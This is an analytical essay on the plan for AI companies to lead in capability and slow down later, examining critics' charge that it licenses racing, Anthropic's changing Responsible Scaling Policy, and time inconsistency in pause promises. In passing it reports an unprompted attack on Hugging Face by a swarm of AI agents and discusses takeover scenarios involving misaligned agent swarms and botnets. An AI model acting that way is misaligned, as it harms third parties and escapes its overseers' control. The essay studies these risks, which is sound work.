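# The objection that planning to lead in AI first and slow down later gives a license to race now

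## The plan to lead first and slow down later

Some AI companies and government advisers defend moving fast by appealing to the lead-then-slow plan, in which a careful developer gets ahead now, stays ahead, and uses its lead to work on safety when the danger is near. They argue that a developer well ahead of its rivals can slow down to make dangerous systems safe without being overtaken, while one in the middle of the pack cannot. Critics answer that developers who follow this plan are moving fast now and only promising to be careful later, so in practice it gives them a license to race.

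### Frontier, lead and threshold

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers able to build them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), the newsletter writer Alberto judged that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up.

A lead is the time, in months, that the nearest rival would need to match what the leading developer or country can already do. Test scores could also measure the gap, but time matters more for this plan because the leader intends to use it to slow down. A company's lead can differ a lot from its country's. An American company may be only weeks ahead of a rival in San Francisco but much further ahead of anyone in China.

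The dangerous threshold is the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards or its alignment failed. (An aligned system pursues what its developers intend.) In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted and with minimal economic damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On his account, the agents' aims were already bad enough in July, but they lacked the power to do much about them.

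The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains in a 2026 essay why a developer near that threshold would need months. At each stage of development, somebody has to make sure that the next stage's systems will be safe. That work takes time, and a developer that runs out of time fails. Handing the research to AI systems speeds it up a great deal, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but how long the systems have still matters.

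Carlsmith explained the idea behind this in an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's goal, on his account, is to keep the most powerful system it has built less powerful than the most powerful system it could build safely. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety research) and a rather weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is). They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. He calls this ability capability restraint: deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI.

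### Why the slowdown comes late

Supporters of the plan give two reasons for a careful developer not to slow down today, even if slowing down is very useful. Both imply that a month of slowdown would be more useful later than now.

One is that earlier models were poor subjects for study. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time, because models then could hardly act coherently in the world or deceive anyone. He likens alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 a gold mine, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time to run the laboratories better, work on alignment, test models for longer, and advance interpretability,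 the science of finding out what happens inside a model.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which condenses a rough plan for a responsible company in the lead, reconstructs the other answer. The later the company slows down, the more its own AI systems speed up safety research, so the more research it gets out of each month. By default, the company should stop scaling when its systems can take over both AI development and safety research from humans. Going further would gain little, because people would have to hold the systems back until they had understood the results.

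Continuing to that point adds a substantial risk of an AI takeover along the way. The planners accept some of that risk in return for more time at the end, when they think they will need it most. They say the company may have to pause earlier if control of the systems breaks down before their preferred stopping point.

### Five premises

Put together, the case for leading first and slowing later needs five things to be true:

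1. Someone will build dangerous AI soon.
2. A careful actor can get or keep a lead.
3. That actor will recognize the moment to slow down.
4. It will then slow down.
5. The time it gains will reduce the risk by more than its racing raised it.

The first premise is meant to rule out the alternative that the careful actor doesn't race at all. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* paraphrases Scott Alexander as asking whether people worried about safety want to lose an arms race, since their efforts would mostly slow the United States while people elsewhere went fast. Amodei similarly writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. For the plan to work, the premise has to hold even if the careful actor stays out. But a leading company is itself one of the reasons dangerous AI may come soon, and Amodei partly concedes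 this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): "Being ahead also accelerates the field."

Planners tend to assume leads of months. The ai2040 roadmap assumes that rivals will overtake the careful company within one to twelve months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a leading company that acts alone two to nine months to spend on safety, compared with one to three years if the US government secures the time and ten years under strong international cooperation. These figures are working assumptions, not measurements. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races ahead, even to gain a lead they can later use to slow down, nobody may end up with much of one.

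The plan depends on the leader knowing when to slow down. If it stops too early, it uses up its months of lead on models it learns little from, and if it stops too late, it has already built the system it feared. Companies try to set the stopping point in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a written threshold helps only if tests can detect when a model has reached it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems that then do the same, also leaves less time to notice. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

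Testing can't settle whether the leader will then slow down, because that depends on people and incentives. The ai2040 planners assume a leadership willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they imagine even this leadership as biased towards continuing. They guess that real companies will scale past the relevant thresholds too quickly, and they expect something "much less reasonable" than their plan to happen in practice. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop", but Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

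The fifth premise, and the easiest to leave out, is that the lead gains more than the race for it loses. If the careful actor's sprint made its rivals sprint too, everyone reaches the dangerous threshold earlier, and the months the leader saves up have to make up for the months the race removed. They might, since late months may be worth more than early ones, but that depends on how many months are gained and lost and how much each is worth. A leader could therefore keep its promise to slow down and still leave the world worse off. Success on the plan's own terms also doesn't guarantee safety. Even ai2040, which assumes a responsible leader with a lead to use, says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. It recommends the plan as an effective use of limited resources for safety, and says outright that the plan does not ensure a high degree of safety.

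### Burning a lead and dropping out

Carlsmith's 2026 essay distinguishes two kinds of slowing down. One is burning a lead, in which an actor slows down alone for no longer than its lead lasts, so that no rival gets ahead. The other is dropping out of the race, in which an actor slows or stops even though rivals will then get ahead.

Suppose that company A has a four-month lead over company B, and that B keeps going at its usual speed whatever A does. On the first of January, A stops making its models more capable and moves its staff to safety work. If the stop lasts three months, A starts again in April with one month of its lead left. If it lasts nine months, B catches up at the beginning of May and has been ahead for five months when A starts again in October. In that case, if the dangerous threshold lies just beyond the point where A stopped, B will cross it first, some time in May, with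 whatever precautions B takes.

The lead-then-slow plan promises the three-month stop but not the nine-month one, even if the safety work turns out to need nine months. Even three months may be generous, because under the ai2040 plan the company would use most of its lead for the pause and keep the rest so that it could proceed carefully afterward with competitors behind it. The example also favors A by assuming that B learns nothing from it. If A's methods leak, B arrives before May.

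Dropping out can still be the right choice. Carlsmith lists several reasons an actor might do so. The risk of going on may be too high, or the actor may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will do it anyway. It may also hope to ease the pressure to race, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. After dropping out, it can continue doing safety research and give it away. In Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer named Magma, being willingly overtaken is one of three outcomes at which the planning stops. The ai2040 roadmap calls this option self-immolation. The roadmap says competitors might not manage to use the safety methods handed to them, but warns that this is a suspiciously convenient belief for a company. It also considers it quite unlikely that a chief executive would allow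 self-immolation.

Both acts are forms of what Carlsmith calls individual restraint, which has the great advantage that a single actor can carry it out without anyone else's consent. But burning a lead gives a company only as much time as its lead, and when a company drops out, those still racing pose the same risks as before. Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because of some interaction among them or with an outside body such as a regulator. In the example, if A and B both stopped for nine months, A would have its nine months of safety work and would still be four months ahead in October. Carlsmith finds this easiest to imagine within one country, where a government can make rules for all its companies, and much harder between rival states.

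The word "pacing", which came into use in 2026, doesn't fit neatly into these distinctions. Amodei uses it to mean slowing progress to give safety work time to keep up, without halting training. Most of his proposal calls for collective action.

### Two versions, and the charge

In the company version of the plan, a safety-minded firm builds the most powerful AI first, sets industry norms, and holds its own models back when they become dangerous. In the national version, the United States and its allies get clearly ahead of their rivals, then use that lead to make offers or apply pressure so that other countries accept common rules for developing AI.

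Not everyone associated with these versions would fully endorse them. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (David Bau, 2026) described Anthropic's founding idea as building the most powerful AI first. Amodei rejects that reading. He says a race to the top means inducing rivals to copy safer practices by competing with them successfully, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he concedes that it works better for a company in the lead. For the national version, Carlsmith quotes 2024 essays by Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, which Carlsmith notes was not mainly about safety, but such a coalition could also enforce a slowdown.

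Critics object that both versions justify speed today with restraint that may never come. The acceleration happens now, and rivals respond to it now, while the slowdown depends on a later decision by whoever is then winning. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning when it called for pacing. The critics dispute premise 4, that the leader will slow down, and premise 5, that its slowing will make up for its racing. They also cast doubt on premise 2, because when every careful actor tries to get ahead, the lead that any of them can use up by slowing down tends to shrink.

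## What critics mean by a license to race

Someone who calls the lead-then-slow plan a license to race may mean that the plan doesn't justify racing and that a company following it does wrong. They may mean that belief in the plan leads people to join, fund or stay at frontier companies they would otherwise have avoided. Or they may doubt its defenders' sincerity and think that talk of future restraint hides a wish for profit or power.

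Each claim needs different evidence. The moral claim depends on how much risk the racing adds, who bears it, and whether those people agreed to it. The causal claim depends on what recruits, investors and rivals would have done if nobody had offered them the plan. People's sincerity can be judged, if at all, by what they say privately and what they do when safety costs them money.

None of the claims follows from the others. A chief executive can sincerely believe that his plan justifies the risk and be wrong, and his sincerity probably makes him better than a liar at drawing other people into the race. A company run by a cynic could, by luck, make the world safer.

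### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post on X had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first". They believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, and that they therefore had the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

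Coxon is making a moral charge against people he considers sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the fear is no marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers express it privately but soften their language for the press. If he's right, his former colleagues can't claim they were unaware of the danger, which arguably makes their conduct harder to excuse. But his testimony is mostly about their fear of AI, and people can sincerely fear AI without sincerely intending to slow down later.

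Two people still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He thought the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Only the fear of competitors is part of the lead-then-slow plan, since the commercial pressure would exist without it.

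According to Calcalist, Coxon argued that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, so he wasn't simply asking Anthropic to drop out. He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway".

### Does the plan bring more people into the race?

Some critics call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, and their account starts at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several other founders worked on them. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei recognized that larger models could be more dangerous and concluded that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Some colleagues preferred to scale more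 gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale.

This was an early lead-then-slow plan, and parts of it failed quickly. In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues published work on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. In June OpenAI offered outside developers access to GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to board members that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the decisions about its deployment a foregone conclusion. So the researchers who wanted to get ahead and then hold back had helped show rivals how to improve their models, and they didn't control whether OpenAI held back.

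The critics also think this group made the race start sooner. They guess that without it, a product like ChatGPT would have come at least a few years later. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, but its leaders wouldn't put comparable resources into scaling it until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited. This is decent evidence that the race didn't have to happen when it did, but the number of years is a guess, and the evidence concerns OpenAI much more than Anthropic.

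The critics also cite Anthropic's own products that competed on capability. In 2023 it offered a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 it released Claude Opus, which many programmers came to prefer, and that October it released an early agent that could operate a computer. The critics concede that none of these was a major advance on what already existed. Anthropic had also trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time Anthropic competed, Google and others were already hurrying, so any acceleration it caused added to a race that OpenAI had started.

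The causal claim is about people and money as well as products. Much of Anthropic's earliest funding came from investors who cared about AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Some of that money might not have gone to a frontier company without a safety mission. Amazon's later investment of billions is harder to attribute to the plan, because a large cloud company has commercial reasons to invest in AI.

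Some of the better evidence on recruitment comes from Amodei. In his November 2026 essay, he denied that the race to the top means rushing to build AI first and explained how it's supposed to work. He wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He describes a similar pull, at times, from customers and the media.

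If that's how it works, rivals become safer because Anthropic is taking people they want. But the same facts fit the causal charge, because a reputation for safety is also bringing talented people into a company that builds frontier models. How much this adds to the race depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Coxon did, doesn't increase the total number of people racing, but a researcher who would otherwise have stayed at a university or campaigned for a pause does, unless the job is purely safety work that doesn't improve Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei doesn't break down the hires this way, so his account can't settle the matter.

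On his Substack, thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December 2026 that Anthropic "is racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and that this induces other companies to join both races. He says Amodei admits this, but Amodei concedes only that being ahead accelerates the field, not that his company is racing to superintelligence. That concession is still enough for the causal claim, which is about how Anthropic's success affects its rivals, whatever the company intends.

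Whether that trade is worth making depends on the quality of the practices that rivals copy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks running the two races together is a bad trade. He also cites Amodei's remark that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If Amodei is right, Anthropic could do some of the good from second place, and the case for being first depends on how much more it could do by leading.

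### Easing the conscience

Pause advocates often say that the plan gives people who fear AI permission to help build it. In their view, someone can work for an AI company, or support one, and still feel on the side of safety.

Resignations are a poor test of whether the plan eases people's consciences. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier laboratories since 2023, so the plan evidently doesn't ease everyone's. But the people whose consciences it does ease stay in their jobs and make no statement, so counting departures can't show how many of them there are.

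Critics suspect that something similar happens with company policies. A policy that makes a developer stop only after a future test gives a warning is easy to accept because it requires no change today. Supporters of such policies are betting that people will be much more willing to stop later than they are now. The critics fear that when the warning comes, everyone with a reason to continue will look for any excuse, and that "better us than someone reckless" will be the easiest one to use.

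A policy's name can also help to license racing. *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* quotes James Payor's complaint that the name implies that scaling responsibly is possible and that there is no reason to just stop. He suggested "AGI Scaling Policy" as a more honest name (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Payor otherwise liked the content, but objected that the name treats a disputed claim as settled.

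There is a real case for waiting. If a slowdown is worth more later and society gets only one chance at a pause, an early pause would waste that chance. An early pause might also use up political support and alienate people who would have backed a later one. Pause advocates answer that people grow more willing to pause as they get used to the idea, that nobody can time the request for the last safe moment, and that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now.

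Events in 2026 partly support both sides. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, by Nolan's count, called for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, partly in response to that summer's incidents. Willingness to slow down therefore rose as the danger became visible, as those who favor waiting predict. But the employees asked only for tools to slow down, and an employee gives up much less by signing such a letter than a company does by stopping.

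### Is it a cover for profit?

The suspicion has an obvious basis. When Coxon left, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says technology companies have a long history of stating one position and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. His example is OpenAI, which tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic's critics make a similar complaint about its response to SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. The company opposed letting the state enforce safety standards before harm had occurred, and gave the bill only qualified support after it was amended.

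Amodei responds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Sincerity is hard to test because the plan requires even a sincere company to make a great deal of money. It needs revenue to buy chips, chips to stay at the frontier, and a place at the frontier to have a lead that would let it slow down later. Fast growth and a large share sale are therefore to be expected whether or not the company is sincere. Broken promises are slightly better evidence, and critics cite Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause, but a sincere company can also give way under pressure. Lobbying against rules that would bind every competitor equally is harder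 to reconcile with the plan, because such rules wouldn't take away the careful company's lead. Even then, a company might honestly think a particular bill is badly drafted.

I don't think outsiders can settle this one, and the moral claim doesn't need them to.

### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

Carlsmith accepts much of the moral charge but went to work at Anthropic anyway, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he came to lead a team studying questions such as the risk from advanced AI. In an essay about the move, he gives a double-digit probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or complete disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this.

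Carlsmith also does not think the benefits of advanced AI currently justify that risk. He thinks a company can defend trying to build superintelligence only by arguing that somebody else might otherwise build it. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, nobody would let any of these companies continue, given how little they know about building it safely.

He explains his decision to join by comparing the current AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it. A frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger, and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks this good outweighs the company's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a particular person's safety work there could be right even if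 Anthropic did more harm than good overall.

So he gives different answers to two questions that the moral claim tends to merge. He thinks the world is probably better off with this company in the race, given that others are racing. But he doesn't think any private company has the right to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and he supports efforts to make sure that none can. A reader can accept both answers, but the first rests largely on his judgment, which he admits might be biased by his salary, his shares in the company, and colleagues who mostly see things the same way. He also warns that outsiders may take his joining as a stronger endorsement than he means.

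Amodei's case for continuing is broader than Carlsmith's, which would no longer hold if everyone else stopped. Amodei's rests on AI's benefits and its safety as well as on the fear of who else might build it. Mowshowitz would like him to state plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The answer would show how much his argument depends on what rivals do. If he would still want to continue, then less careful competitors are only one of his reasons.

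### The surgeon who practices

Training surgeons raises a similar moral problem. Trainees operate on difficult cases that a senior colleague would handle slightly better, because in ten years hospitals will need surgeons with that experience. Today's patients bear the extra risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Few people object to this, so a deferred benefit can sometimes excuse a present risk.

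We accept trainee surgeons operating on patients because of how hospitals arrange the training. The patient needs the operation anyway and has agreed to it, ideally knowing who will perform it. The trainee has already practiced on simulators and easier cases. A senior surgeon stands beside her and can take over, and if the operation goes wrong, it harms one person. Somebody else decides when she is ready to work alone. If the patient hadn't consented or no senior surgeon were present, her future usefulness would do little to justify the operation, even if she sincerely meant to save lives later.

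A frontier company meets some of these conditions. If Amodei is right that earlier models were too simple to teach much about alignment, they could not have served as a simulator to practice on. And as long as models stay below the dangerous threshold, studying them can't by itself cause a catastrophe. But much of the present risk comes from racing, which brings the threshold closer for everyone. If each difficult operation the trainee performed made a deadly epidemic arrive a little sooner, the patient's consent would no longer be enough, because people in the next town would also bear a risk they hadn't agreed to.

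Defenders will say that the comparison leaves out a second, careless surgeon who will operate if she steps back. If there really is one, she can tell her current patient that his own chances are better with her. This argument is close to Carlsmith's justification, and it's easier to defend than an appeal to the benefit for future patients, because the person who bears the risk is also the one who gains.

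A careful surgeon can excuse performing a dangerous operation by saying that a careless surgeon would otherwise do it, but only if the careless one would operate whatever she does. She can't use this excuse if he took up these operations because she was making a name with them, or if he is telling his own patients that she is the careless one. And if a hospital director offers to stop both of them from operating until somebody knows how to do it safely, she ought to be relieved.

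She owes her explanation to the patient, because he bears the risk. Her colleagues and the people she may one day save can't accept it on his behalf. With AI, everyone who could die in a catastrophe is in the patient's position. The company would have to tell them its own estimate of the risk and why it thinks rivals would go ahead regardless, and give them some way to refuse.

In practice, people would have to refuse the risk through their governments. Axios reported that on the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A defender of the plan could call that a form of consent, given by an elected government for its citizens, but it would cover Americans at most, and the risk isn't confined to them.

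## Whether a promise to stop later can be believed

The leaders of a company trying to lead in AI can sincerely promise to slow down later and still have no good reason to keep that promise when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But if people build anyway, its best option will be to pay for dams to protect the town. People can foresee this, so they build. The government would be breaking its word without having changed its values or learned anything new. The announcement was meant to discourage building, and once the houses are there, sticking to it only does harm.

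A promise to stop at the dangerous threshold can fail in the same way, because the company gets much of the benefit early. The promise attracts worried recruits and investors and persuades critics and lawmakers to leave the company alone. By the time the company reaches the threshold, it has already hired the recruits and spent the money, so it has more to lose than to gain by keeping the promise.

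### A promise in numbers

Suppose a developer scores its options in points. It gains 50 points from outsiders' support if they believe it will stop. If it stops for a year at the threshold, it loses 30 points, mostly from lost customers and lost lead. If it continues, it loses 10 points, which is its own estimate of how much avoiding the danger is worth.

| What happens | Early support | Cost at the threshold | Total |
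|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer stops | +50 | −30 | +20 |
| The developer promises nothing and keeps going | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Outsiders believe the promise and the developer keeps going | +50 | −10 | +40 |

An honest developer deciding whether to make the promise compares +20 with −10 and sincerely prefers to race and then stop. At the threshold, it already has the 50 points whatever it does. It now compares a loss of 30 from stopping with a loss of 10 from continuing, so it keeps going. The developer hasn't lied or changed its mind about the danger, but outsiders who can do the same sums shouldn't believe its promise.

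The usual remedy is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. Suppose the developer counts the danger of continuing as a loss of 10 points, and a public outcry would add 25. Continuing then means a loss of 35 points, which is more than the loss from stopping, so the developer stops. But the penalty has to be large enough when the time comes to stop, and by then the loss from stopping has probably grown. The market for AI is larger, a rival is close behind, and employees and investors are counting on growth. If stopping would now mean a loss of 60 points, the same outcry won't be enough. The developer also makes its own estimate of the danger, and its staff have every reason to lower it from 10 to 5.

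Even a developer that cares only about the world's safety may conclude, once it reaches the threshold, that stopping would just put a worse developer in the lead. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it withdrew its own promise.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions they called for. A model belonged at ASL-3, for example, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing the model, the company had to have experts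 test it and find that they couldn't get seriously dangerous help from it, even when they tried hard.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build more capable models faster than it could put the precautions in place. It planned to test for the next level each time it increased the effective computing power behind a model fourfold, and at least every three months. It set the tests to give a warning somewhat before the real danger. After a warning, it would stop training unless the precautions were ready, and resume only once they were or once it had established that the test was too cautious.

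Some details made the promise easier to keep. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not excuse the same risk from its own. It foresaw one exception, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it said it would consult governments and explain itself in public as far as possible.

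But Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without any outsider's agreement. Its board had to approve changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

Anthropic emphasized the pause commitment at the time. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

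By then Anthropic had already widened the exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but giving their own views, describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act. So about a year after rejecting other companies' recklessness as an excuse, Anthropic had accepted a version of that excuse, though in a footnote that many readers seem to have missed.

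### What version 3.0 took out

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved many of the stronger precautions, including security that could keep out well-resourced state hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following those recommendations alone.

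Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, then, it dropped its commitment to pause before that commitment had required it to stop.

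In place of the old promise, Anthropic agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, and to grade itself publicly on those goals. It says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. If it decides to proceed with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning in the Risk Report, and the board and the trust must approve.

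Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay, in an appendix about competitors. One applies when it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This is nearly an explicit promise to use up a lead, but it does not commit Anthropic to dropping out of the race.

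Even as a promise to use up a lead, Anthropic's commitment may require very little. In the earlier example, company A is four months ahead of company B. A reasonable person could say that B will "soon" have an equally capable model, in which case the commitment would never require A to stop. Anthropic's wording lets it decide whether the commitment applies to most leads of the length that planners imagine.

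Anthropic also promised to delay if every competitor at or near that level could make a strong case for safety and Anthropic could not. It warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether either set of conditions held, and would have to use its judgment.

Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, the company began with strong precautions for future models and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker precautions and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In an April 2 update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. But every company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders no particular reason to expect a pause.

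### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the general idea of responsible scaling policies. He takes significant responsibility for the change and is mostly enthusiastic about it.

He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers practices they could later require of everyone, and build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of this depended on ironclad promises, and that a company will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly set. His best example is Anthropic's work on stopping users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities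 had to contribute, and he doubts the work would have gone as well without a public goal.

The higher safety levels worked less well. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching the next dangerous capabilities within two years, and the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Staff could make desperate bets on extreme security measures, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect.

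He also says that, under the pause commitment, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy, dropping that threshold and keeping only a higher one. Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for a long time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says staff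 were discussing something like it as early as January 2025.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company may spend a long time unable to prove either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone while the evidence was this unclear would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, and has listed some in a private document. But he doesn't trust himself or anyone else to specify them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

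This is a serious argument against a badly written rule, but it also describes time inconsistency from the viewpoint of somebody who watched it happen. As the date for keeping the promise approached, keeping it looked less and less sensible to the people who would have to, and their own measurements came under pressure. Karnofsky would remove the penalty so that the company can report the danger honestly. That probably improves the reports, but the company can then report a serious danger and continue.

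Another solution would be to keep the penalty and have someone else do the measuring. In the document that removed its pause commitment, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, but it wouldn't bind itself until such a system existed.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, which in the company's view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to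 drop the commitment openly and offer something else instead.

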